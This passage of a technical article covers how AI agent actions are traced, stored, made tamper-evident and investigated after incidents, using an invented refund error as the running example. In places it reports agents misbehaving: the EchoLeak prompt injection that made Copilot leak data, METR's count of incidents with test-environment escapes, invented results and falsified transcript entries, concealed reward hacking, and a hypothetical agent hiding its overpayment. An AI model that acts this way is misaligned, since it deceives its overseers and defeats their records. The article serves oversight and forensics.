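The shop can at least measure how many spans it has lost. OpenTelemetry defines a metric that counts every span a library creates, including those it does not record. On a day with 2,000 refunds, the harness should create 12,000 spans. If the database contains only 11,400 of them, 600 are missing. The count does not show which ones, so an investigator still cannot conclude that an action never happened just because it has no span.

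### Tail sampling and the refund that raised no error

According to OpenTelemetry, head sampling alone cannot ensure that a company keeps every trace with an error. Tail sampling addresses this by delaying the decision about which traces to keep. The services send all their spans to a collector, a program that gathers the spans of each trace, waits, and then applies rules to the spans that have arrived. OpenTelemetry's sample configuration has one rule that keeps traces with an error status and another that keeps traces at random.

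Rules that keep traces with errors, slow responses or high costs would all miss the €4,500 refund. If the random rule keeps 10% of traces, the refund's trace has a 10% chance of being stored, the same as the trace of any correct refund.

A rule that keeps traces of refunds above €1,000 would have the same weakness as an alert on such refunds, since somebody has to think of it beforehand. It would be safer to keep every trace in which the agent calls a tool that moves money, deletes data or contacts someone outside the company. The shop can write that rule without predicting what will go wrong, because it only needs to know which actions could do damage.

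Tail sampling can also miss failures that occur late in a long run. Grafana Labs' *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, which documents the company's version of OpenTelemetry's tail sampler, gives a default wait of 30 seconds from the first span. That is long enough for a refund that takes 5.3 seconds, but a coding agent may work for hours, and the collector would decide whether to keep its trace based on the first 30 seconds. If the agent deletes a database in the third hour, the deletion will not affect that decision.

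Engineers can lengthen the wait, but then the collector must hold every unfinished run in memory. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* lists separate counters for traces that the collector had to drop before the wait ended and for traces that were too large. Long runs with full text are the most likely to fall into either group. Grafana Labs adds that all spans of a trace must reach the same collector for it to make a good sampling decision.

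### Retroactive sampling

Tail sampling is expensive because every span has to cross the network before the collector can discard it. Zhang and colleagues, who presented their work at the NSDI conference in 2023, found a way to avoid this. Their system, Hindsight, relies on the fact that a program can write trace data to its own machine's memory very cheaply, and that most of the cost comes from sending and processing it. It works like this:

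1. Every program writes all its trace data to a reserved block of memory on its machine, 1 GB by default. New traces gradually overwrite old ones.
2. As a request moves between machines, it leaves behind pointers to the other machines involved, which the paper calls breadcrumbs.
3. When a program detects a symptom, such as an exception or an unusually slow response, it sends out a trigger with the trace identifier.
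4. A coordinator follows the breadcrumbs, and each machine that handled the request sends its part of the trace to storage.

The paper compares this to a car's dash-cam, which saves the last hour of footage when it detects a jolt.

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues built a network of 93 services modelled on traffic at Alibaba. They marked a random 1% of requests as rare cases and measured how many of these each method captured in full.

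| Method | Rare cases captured in full | Loss of peak throughput | Maximum network use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Close to none | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Tail sampling, with services waiting for the collector | At best 47 per second, at 6,000 requests per second | 42% | 72.2 MB/s |
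| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

Ordinary tail sampling did badly because its queues filled and the services dropped individual spans, which left most traces incomplete. At peak load it captured 1.44 complete rare cases per second, fewer than the 1.64 that head sampling captured by chance.

Hindsight also helps with two of the gaps described earlier. A separate process manages the memory block, so the trace survives if the application crashes, though not if the whole machine crashes. A trigger can collect the traces of other requests along with that of the request that showed the symptom. In a test on a file system, 10 resource-intensive requests delayed the requests queued behind them. Hindsight collected the traces of all 10. The delayed requests' own traces would not have shown which requests caused the delay.

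The main test shows that Hindsight can retrieve a trace once a program has flagged it. It doesn't show that programs can recognise failures, because the experimenters' software marked the rare cases. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to problems whose symptoms a program can detect quickly. They estimate that 1 GB holds about a minute of traces. With 100 MB, Hindsight recovered over 90% of traces when the trigger came three seconds late, but under 20% when it came 6.4 seconds late. The shop might not discover its bad refund until an accountant checks the bank statement weeks later, which would be too late to recover the trace.

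However, that one-minute limit applies to services that produce about 17 MB of trace data per second. A refund run, including its text, might be 20 kB, so 2,000 runs a day would produce 40 MB, and 1 GB would hold 25 days of them. At that rate the shop might as well write everything to disk, where it would also survive a restart.

Companies with far more traffic may still find the approach useful. VictoriaMetrics (2026), a monitoring company, describes a version that sends only the attributes the collector needs for its decision and fetches the rest if the collector chooses the trace. It notes that companies using ordinary tail sampling may pay to transfer all their traces between regions and then keep at most 10% of them.

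### The cost of storing everything

The usual objection to full records is that agents process too much text to store. Consider a fairly long run with 40 model calls and an average context of 50,000 tokens. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so if the harness stores the whole context of every call, the run comes to:

40 × 50,000 × 4 bytes = 8 MB

Most of this is repetition. Each prompt contains the previous one, so the harness only needs to store what each call adds. If the context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, it contains every addition exactly once by the end:

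100,000 × 4 bytes = 0.4 MB

If each of *n* calls adds *d* tokens, storing every context whole takes *d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, while storing only the additions takes *d* × *n*. Storing whole contexts therefore takes (*n* + 1)/2 times as many tokens, or about 20 times as many for 40 calls. An investigator can still recover the exact context of the 23rd call by joining the first 23 additions. If the harness compacts the conversation, it has to store the new, shorter context in full and add to that from then on.

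Neither figure is large for tracing. Zhang and colleagues report that a single traced request at Facebook generates several megabytes of data, and that the company captures about a billion traces a day.

Storage also costs little compared with running the model. If storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping 8 MB for a year costs about 0.2 cents, and keeping 0.4 MB costs about 0.01 cents. The model processes two million input tokens in the same run, which even at a low price of $0.10 per million costs 20 cents, about 100 times as much as storing every context whole. A monitoring product that indexes all the text for searching would cost more than plain files, and screenshots would take far more space than text. An agent that takes a 1 MB screenshot before each of its 40 calls would add 40 MB.

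A company can also sample its spans and still keep all the text. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it on the span. Instrumentation that supports this should pass on the text whether or not the sampler keeps the span. If the sampler drops the span, the reference is lost too, so the company should also file the text under the run's identifier and the time. Privacy is a better reason than cost for storing less, and may require the company to delete the text after a set period.

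## What must be recorded to reconstruct an agent's behaviour?

Text is cheap to store, so the shop can keep far more of each run than a default trace contains. Two groups of researchers have drawn up lists of what the harness should keep. Ezell and colleagues wrote theirs mainly for investigating accidents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) wrote theirs, in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, for investigating attacks on agents, with input from 23 experts in universities and industry. Neither group tested its list by investigating an incident with full records, so both lists are informed opinion about what would help.

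Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what an existing agent leaves behind on disk. They set up a virtual machine with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, send emails and manage a calendar. They gave the assistant a series of tasks, copied the disk after each one and compared each copy with the one before. They studied only one version of one agent on one operating system, but their findings show which records can be missing even when an agent keeps detailed transcripts.

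The table combines these sources into ten records and applies them to the €4,500 refund. The case is invented, including the details that first appear in the table.

| Record | In the refund | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input to each model call | Standing instructions, tool definitions, the customer's message, "4500" | What information did the model have when it requested the payment? |
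| Outputs and available reasoning text | The request to refund 4500 and any text before it | What reason, if any, did the model give for the amount? |
| Model version and token-sampling settings | model-x-2026-08, with its usual randomness | Which model should the shop test, and with what settings? |
| Harness version and tool definitions | Release 3.2; "get_order returns the price of an order" | Did the model have any warning about units, and did the harness have a check that failed? |
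| Tool arguments and results | `get_order` returned "4500"; `issue_refund` received 4500 | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
| Memory read and written | None | Did an earlier run influence this one? |
| Identity and permissions | The agent's own account, with no limit on refunds | On whose authority did the agent pay? |
| Human approvals | None required | Did a person agree to the payment, and what did that person see? |
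| Order and time of each action | Lookup at 1.41 s, payment at 3.03 s | Which events came early enough to influence the payment? |
| State of the outside world before and after | The supplier's price of 4500, in cents; a bank balance €4,500 lower | What did "4500" mean, and did the money move? |

### What the model received and what it wrote

A harness can save every message without saving the exact input to the model, because it may add retrieved passages, shorten long results or filter out suspicious text before each call. OpenClaw writes a detailed transcript of each conversation, but Gruber and Hilgert found that it does not store the assembled context. One of its files sometimes lists the memory and instruction files that the harness inserted, with the number of characters from each, but the list may cover only the most recent state. Gruber and Hilgert could recover a file's old text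 from the tool calls in the transcript if the agent had read or edited the file, but the transcript did not record changes that a user made in a text editor.

The context around a request can change what an agent does with it. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, depending on the context. An attacker's text may also be in the context only briefly. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want developers to store the full context during the run, in a form that resists tampering.

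Outputs are easier to keep, but the provider determines how complete the reasoning text is. OpenClaw saves whatever the provider returns, which for current Claude and Gemini models, and for OpenAI's models in Codex, is only a summary and an encrypted version of the reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, comprehensive and useful, but they also cite studies in which reasoning text often omitted cues that had shaped the model's answer. A line such as "the order cost €4,500" in the refund agent's reasoning text would be good evidence of a unit error, but an investigator could conclude very little if the text did not discuss the price.

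According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers should also log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. A harness can log a rejected plan only if the model writes it down and the provider passes it on. No harness can log influence directly, so investigators have to test for it.

### Which model, harness and tools were in use

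Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model version, along with settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, if those settings are not sensitive. These details rarely explain an incident, but without them investigators don't know which system to rerun. OpenClaw records the model used for each conversation and any change of model partway through. A deployer must still trust the provider about which version answered. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the EU's AI Act points toward a need to attest the model version, though the Act does not yet define attestation as a forensic method.

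The harness and the tool definitions change too, often more frequently than the model. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log these changes so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the problem. The full text of the tool definitions is worth keeping because the model relies on it to choose and use tools, and because a tool that looks harmless can have malicious instructions hidden in its description.

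Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's records contain the names of the available tools and the length of their descriptions, but not the descriptions as the model received them. Its runtime logs contain fuller lists, but these are not linked to particular conversations, so an investigator has to match them by time. OpenClaw also deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up.

In the refund case, who has to fix the problem could depend on the wording of the `get_order` definition. If the definition specified a price in euros, the tool violated its own specification. If a note in the definition specified that some suppliers list prices in cents, the model failed to take it into account, and converting this one supplier's prices might not prevent the next mistake.

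### What the agent did and what it remembered

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a tool can malfunction, or an agent can pick the wrong tool, pass it the wrong arguments or use several tools in the wrong order. To distinguish these cases, investigators need the arguments and results of every call. It helps to store each result exactly as the tool returned it, even though the model's next input should also contain it. If `get_order` had returned "45.00" and the harness had removed the decimal point, the model would have received the same "4500", but the fault would have been in the harness.

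A complete list of a web-browsing agent's actions may still be hard to interpret. A log might show a click at certain coordinates but not that the approve button was there. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap. They would like software to translate low-level events into meaningful ones, but consider how to do so an open problem. Until that is solved, a team would have to store the page or a screenshot along with the click.

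Memory needs its own record because it can change between the incident and the investigation. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend logging everything the agent reads from memory and writes to it, partly to detect tampering. A version number is enough for a versioned source that the agent cannot change, but they want the full contents recorded for memory that the agent can write to. The agent that noted on Monday that the new supplier's prices were in euros overpaid on Thursday after reading the note. If an employee corrects the note on Friday and the shop keeps only the current file, an investigator will find only the corrected note, which does not explain the overpayment.

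### On whose authority the agent acted

An agent may use a particular person's permissions or have its own account. Pustozerova and colleagues want the identity behind each tool call recorded, because it can show whether someone assigned permissions badly or the agent got around an access control. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record how the agent gained access, for instance by using the user's or developer's credentials or by creating an account itself. Pustozerova and colleagues also list authentication tokens, which are digital keys, among the items to record. An identifier for each token would usually be enough, and would keep usable keys out of the log.

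The record should also show who gave the agent its task, since this may have been another agent. OpenClaw's main agent can hand work to temporary subagents, whose transcripts label the main agent's instructions as messages from the user. Gruber and Hilgert were able to trace these instructions back to the main agent through identifiers in other files. An investigator with only the subagent's transcript might wrongly hold a person responsible for them.

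Human approvals raise a similar problem. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy an agent has by design from the autonomy it exercised during the incident. Suppose the shop's policy requires an employee to approve every refund above €1,000, but the employee receives hundreds of requests a day and approves each within a second. The agent is then almost unsupervised in practice, even though it was designed to be closely supervised. An entry that contains only "approved" and a name would not show this. The shop also needs to record how long the employee took and what text was on the screen, which might have been "Refund €4,500" or only "Refund order 8831". With some models, OpenClaw shows its user only the final message, without the tool calls and reasoning text, so the user may have seen much less than the transcript contains.

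### Time and the outside world

Timestamps let investigators rule out causes, since a result that arrived after a decision cannot have influenced it. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks and delays among the difficulties of running agents in parallel on several machines. The harness can avoid this problem within a single run by numbering the actions. Investigators can order actions from different runs by using a shared event, such as one agent reading a file that another must already have written.

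The state of the outside world is the hardest thing to record, because most of it belongs to other people. Ezell and colleagues ask for the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Huo and colleagues say that a test of the whole system has to check effects such as files written, database entries changed and calls to external services. No harness can copy the whole outside world, but it can save the database rows that a tool is about to change, and save them again afterwards.

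### The one missing record that would leave the refund unexplained

The shop could manage with any one of most of the ten records missing, because they overlap. If the log of tool results were missing, the exact input to the second model call would still contain "4500", and the shop could check in the harness's code whether anything had altered the figure on the way. If the exact input were missing, the shop would lose the customer's message, but the match between the lookup and the payment would still suggest that the figure came from the lookup. Without the model version, the shop could not run a proper test, but it would know where the figure came from.

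The other nine records cannot replace a record of the state of the outside world. Inside the harness, the lookup returned 4500 and the agent paid 4500, which is consistent with a correct refund on an order that cost €4,500. If the supplier's system still lists prices in cents, an investigator can easily find out what the figure meant. But suppose this was the first refund on the supplier's orders, and the supplier switched to euros the following week without keeping its old records. The lookup now returns 45. The earlier figure might have been a price in cents, a typing error that the supplier has since corrected, or the price of a different order that the supplier's system returned by mistake. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and more detail about the model would not help to choose between them. `get_order` could have prevented this uncertainty by saving the supplier's complete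 response, including any currency field, alongside the price the customer had paid.

A shop with default tracing has neither copy of the tool result, so it could not even tell a unit error from a case where the model received "45" and multiplied it by 100, or one where the model followed an instruction in the customer's message.

### Matching records to possible causes

Good records do not tell an investigator which causes to look for. Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to generate hypotheses about the causes of an incident and to identify the records that can test each one. Their three categories divide into more specific ones:

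| Category | Where the cause may lie | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, standing instructions, the harness | System documentation, change logs, logs of each part of the harness |
| Contextual factors | The definition of the task, the tools, the available information | The user's prompt, outside information, tool versions, documentation, state and errors |
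| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, carrying out an action | Reasoning text, outputs and actions |

Reasoning text, outputs and timestamps are relevant to all three categories. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a flaw observable in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. In the refund case, the agent made an error of understanding. If it had overlooked a currency field because of a long context, that would have been an error of observation.

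Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot's model reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, they could identify a factor in each of the framework's categories: the harness had failed to filter the input and output, the inbox contained a malicious message, and the model had complied with it. But they could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second. They conclude that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the change logs for Microsoft's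 defences.

Since such records can be sensitive, Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain redacted logs, the exact versions of the model and the system, and a basic description of the tools. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component and the details of each tool interaction, in case investigators ask for them.

Analysts can use the framework to study a single incident, or to compare many if companies fill in their reports in the same way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes both kinds of analysis and calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". The cognitive categories are the least reliable because the evidence for them comes largely from reasoning text, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that the underlying science is immature.

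### METR's framework for investigating propensities

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. METR's proposal covers cases where an agent has taken sophisticated actions against its developers' or users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 such incidents at major developers, including escapes from test environments and invented results.

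METR would have investigators first establish the scope and character of the behaviour, including which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, and how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, for example in particular runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outcomes and so makes the behaviour that led to them more likely.

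For this, The Decoder reports, METR asks for several kinds of access:

- Investigators should be able to run every model involved, to see whether it behaves the same way in similar situations.
- They need complete transcripts of the relevant incidents, or the environments in which the agents ran, so that they can reconstruct what happened.
- They should be able to interview the developer's staff, who may know of decisions that no document contains.
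- They should be able to search the training data with classifiers, which here means giving a language model a written description of the behaviour and having it label each piece of data. This could show, for instance, how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For more thorough investigations, METR suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the resulting model differs. This is a more direct test than searching the training data, because data can resemble the bad behaviour without having caused it. It is also much more expensive, because researchers have to repeat at least part of the training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

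Ezell and colleagues mainly want to find the causes of a particular incident so that someone can correct them, while METR wants to know what the incident reveals about the model. The frameworks overlap, because Ezell and colleagues include training among their system factors and, for severe incidents, want investigators to have access to the model, possibly including its internal workings. The shop could apply Ezell and colleagues' framework to its refund within a few days, using its own records and the supplier's documentation, and then fix the fault. METR's framework would be excessive for a unit error, and the shop could not obtain the training data anyway. If the agent had noticed the overpayment and altered the order to conceal it, a cap on refunds would no longer be enough. The provider would need to find out whether the model also conceals its mistakes in other work.

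### Actions and dispositions

Gruber and Hilgert separate reconstructing an agent's actions from explaining them. Reconstruction establishes what the agent did and when. Investigators then trace each action to its origin and classify it as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The €4,500 payment was derived from an ambiguous instruction, because the customer asked for a refund without giving an amount. Investigators can classify actions this way from the records of a single run, if the records are good.

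A disposition, however, concerns what the model would do in other runs. Suppose one refund agent overpays whenever a price has no unit, while another overpays once in 100,000 refunds for no apparent reason. At 2,000 refunds a day, the second agent would cause an incident about every 50 days. The shop investigates a run because it went wrong, so the transcript it examines could be identical for both agents.

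To tell the two agents apart, the shop has to run the model again. If it repeats the request 100 times and gets no overpayment, it can rule out the first agent. It can also be fairly confident that the overpayment rate is below 3%, since an agent with a 3% rate would complete 100 runs without overpaying only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). That result does not come close to ruling out the second agent. The runs also cover only one request. Answering METR's question about whether an agent would have gone further requires tests in situations that never arose during the incident.

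Repeated runs can measure a tendency but cannot identify its cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several training changes, each apparently beneficial, might have combined to produce the flattery. A user's conversation log could record the flattery but not those changes.

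An investigator also needs the training history to judge how far to trust the reasoning text. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment on reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking could lead them to hide it. Reasoning text with no sign of bad intent is therefore weaker evidence if the developer has penalised such signs in training. Outside investigators cannot tell this from the transcript and depend on the developer for the information. METR's examination of the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI did not cover the earlier incidents from training, according to the part of its report that the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted.

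## Can the records be trusted?

An investigator who has all ten records still has to decide how far to trust them. Suppose the shop's log contains an entry for a refund of 4500. The entry is accurate if the harness sent that figure to the payment service, and it has integrity if nobody has changed it since. The log is complete if it contains every refund the agent paid. A log can have any of these properties without the others. Financial auditors test separately whether recorded events happened and whether any events are missing from the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. Cryptography can help a great deal with integrity, but very little with accuracy or completeness.

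### Hash chains

A hash function converts data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256-bit hashes. A computer can hash a log entry in microseconds, but nobody knows how to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash. In a hash chain, the logging software computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

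A toy hash function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `get_order` returned 4500 | 7 × 0 + 4,500 = 4,500 | 512 |
| 2. `issue_refund` sent 4500 | 7 × 512 + 4,500 = 8,084 | 108 |
| 3. The payment service returned code 200 | 7 × 108 + 200 = 956 | 956 |

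Suppose an employee later changes the amount in the second entry to 45. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 7 × 512 + 45 = 3,629, which leaves a remainder of 638, but the log contains 108. If the employee also replaces 108 with 638, the third hash should be 678 instead of 956, so the break has only moved down one entry. (The toy function would be useless in practice, because an amount of 5497 gives the same hash as 4500.)

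Someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash after the change. The chain then ends in 678, with no break. Only a person who kept the old final hash, 956, can tell that the log used to be different, so somebody outside the shop has to hold the latest hash. If the shop sent it to its accountant every midnight, the accountant could detect any later change to the entries made up to then. The following day's entries would be unprotected until the next midnight. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that logs agents' tool decisions in a hash chain, provides the latest hash on request so that operators can store it elsewhere.

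Haber and Stornetta (1991) linked records in this way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* to prevent a time-stamping service from backdating documents for a dishonest customer. Each certificate includes information from the one before, and the customers keep the certificates. The service therefore cannot insert a document into last month's sequence without contradicting certificates that other customers already have. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that the service could still prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

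*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect the log on a computer that an intruder might take over. The logging software authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder obtains only the current key and can't compute earlier keys from it, so they can't forge earlier entries. They can delete those entries, but a trusted second machine will detect the deletion at the next contact. Entries written after the takeover are unprotected, because the intruder then controls what the computer logs. The same limit applies if an AI agent gains control of the machine that holds its own log.

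### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor may have to go through all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries it works like this:

1. The software hashes each entry, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄.
3. It hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root, which it sends to the auditor.

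To prove later that the second entry was in the log, the shop gives the auditor that entry along with h₁ and h₃₄. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with h₁ and then with h₃₄, and compares the final hash with the root. The auditor doesn't need to read the other three entries, which may concern other customers.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For the shop's 42,000 refunds over three weeks, a proof takes 16 hashes of 32 bytes, or 512 bytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a version that could prove an event was in a log of 80 million events with 3 KB of data, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. An auditor with yesterday's root and today's can also use their tree to check that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Crosby and Wallach stress that none of this works unless somebody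 checks. Auditors also have to compare the roots they received, in case the log's operator gave them different versions.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) applied these methods to agents and measured what each contributes. Their recorder links the entries in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them, and publishes a hash derived from each tree's root on a public blockchain. They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only changes to the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. The chain and trees together exposed every edit and deletion. Neither method exposed any of the ten forks, in which someone keeps two internally valid versions of a log, but comparison with the published hashes exposed them all.

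The recorder took about 48 microseconds per event, and Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The shop's harness writes 12,000 spans a day, so it would pay about $100 a year. A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a third party to hold the hashes, and the shop and its accountant could use email instead.

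### Why a valid chain can contain a false record

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including its mistakes. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to its log and made its harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

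Records can mislead even when nobody intends them to. Dai and colleagues also ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, unmodified. It accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model requested several at once, the harness rejected the reply and asked again, but stored neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Every entry in those records was true, but an investigator would have no reason to suspect that the model had first asked for something else.

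Careful reading is a poor substitute for a check. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records and asked readers to judge the altered and original copies separately. The best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had rejected alterations that were easy to spot, so these figures apply to changes made with some care.

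Completeness is even harder to verify, because a missing event leaves nothing to hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not aim for it. An action that bypasses their recorder never enters the log, and an investigator can detect the omission only with a second record from another source.

### Harness, proxy or operating system

A deployer can capture an agent's activity in three main places. The harness can write its own log. A proxy, such as the gateway that some companies already have, can copy the traffic between the harness and the model. The operating system can record the programs that start, the files they change and the network connections they open.

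| Place of capture | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Prompts, outputs, tool arguments and results, approvals, compaction | Anything its code fails to log, and what a program does after the harness starts it |
| Proxy between harness and model | Each request and reply as it crossed the network | What the tools did, the final tool result if the harness never sends it to the model, and traffic that takes another route |
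| Operating system | Programs, files, network connections, and whether a program reported failure | The reason for an action, and anything that happens on other machines |

The proxy's copy cannot show whether the harness gave the model correct information. If the harness had dropped the decimal point from "45.00", both its log and the proxy's copy could contain "4500". The order service's log would have the original "45.00".

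The operating system's record is more useful for some agents than for others. The refund agent only contacts other services, so the operating system on its machine would record some network connections and little else. A coding agent may run a script that starts ten other programs. Its harness might log only one successful tool call, while the operating system can record all ten programs and the files they touched.

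*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines two records of a coding agent's activity because neither is sufficient alone. The software reads messages to and from the model at the point where the agent's program encrypts or decrypts them, and it records system events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It links a model's reply to later events using three clues: which program started which, whether the event came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether the same file names or commands appear in both. On three programming tasks, each run three times, the software slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

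Those clues fail when an agent schedules a script that another program runs an hour later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by attaching a label to each exchange with the model. The kernel passes the label to the programs that the agent starts, to the files they write, and to any program that later opens one of those files. On a single machine, the labels therefore connect agents that communicate through a shared file, which ordinary traces do not. The labelling slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. However, Bao and colleagues tested it on only two incidents, both of which they created, and have not measured how often it attaches a label wrongly or misses a connection. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), who built a similar system in *Agent-Warden*, caution that their marks indicate a possible influence, not that particular data passed from one program to another.

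Records made outside the harness are also more trustworthy because the agent is less likely to be able to change them. An agent that can run commands on the harness's machine may be able to write to the harness's log, and METR found falsified transcript entries when it examined the Hugging Face intrusion. Even a record made in the kernel is safe only while the agent does not control the kernel, and Cui and colleagues assume that it does not. In their most tightly controlled runs, Dai and colleagues therefore kept the proxy's log under a separate database account and blocked every network route except the one through the proxy. No outside connection bypassed the proxy in any of those 84 runs.

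The deployer can't alter the provider's copy either. Dai and colleagues retrieved it for all 708 model calls in the same runs, and every one matched their proxy's log byte for byte. If a deployer is suspected of rewriting both its own logs, the provider's copy can establish what passed between the harness and the model, as long as the provider has kept it.

### Checking one record against another

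If the shop's log lists 2,000 refunds for a day and the bank statement lists 2,001 payments, the extra payment may be one that the agent made and the harness failed to log, or one that an employee made by hand. Equal totals would not prove the log correct, since one missing refund and one invented refund cancel out. The shop has to match individual payments, looking for bank payments with no log entry, which suggest that the log is incomplete, and for log entries with no bank payment, which suggest that the payment failed or never happened.

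*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the fraction of an agent's relevant actions that appear in the record. The shop can calculate this fraction only because the bank provides an independent count of the refunds. Without that count, the shop would have to use the number of logged refunds as the total, and the result would always be 100%.

Dai and colleagues automated the comparison in both directions, using the proxy's log and the harness's record. In the 84 runs for which they fixed all the rules in advance, their software found 64 of 66 alterations. It also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these flags were for replies that SWE-agent really had failed to store. In an earlier test, the software found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the rules written beforehand it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these alarms came from final tool results, which the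 harness records but never sends to the model. Anyone setting up such a comparison will probably need time to learn which mismatches are normal. The tests involved only programming tasks of at most seven minutes each.

Agreement between two records is evidence only if they could have disagreed. In the refund, "4500" appears in the lookup result, the model's request and the payment, but the last two are copies of the first. Their agreement shows that nothing changed the figure along the way, but doesn't make it more likely that the order cost €4,500.

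Dai and colleagues tested a case where two records contained the same error. They made a harness report a failing test as a pass, both to the model and in its own record. The proxy's log also contained the false result, because it copies exactly what the harness sent. The operating system had separately recorded that the test program ended with a failure code. That record exposed the false report in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

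Comparing records also shows which claims an investigator can settle. In a teaching example by Zhao, a company's policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its AI agent sends to outsiders. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, all three records match, including a hash of the attachment. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. This email alone refutes the claim that the agent always followed the policy, provided the server's log is complete for that period. An investigator can't determine whether a third email was approved, because the company lost the server's log for the hour in question.

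To support the claim, by contrast, the company would have to show that it has examined every email, which it can do only because all outgoing mail has to pass through the gateway. The shop can check refunds in a similar way, since no money can leave its account without appearing on the bank statement. But it has no such record of what the agent tells customers unless the messages pass through a system that keeps its own copies.

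### Reasoning text as testimony

A proxy and a hash chain can establish that the model produced a piece of reasoning text before it requested the payment, but not that the text describes how the model arrived at the amount. Investigators should treat the text like a witness's account of their own conduct, which may be informative but needs to be supported by other evidence. They need not assume that the model intends to mislead.

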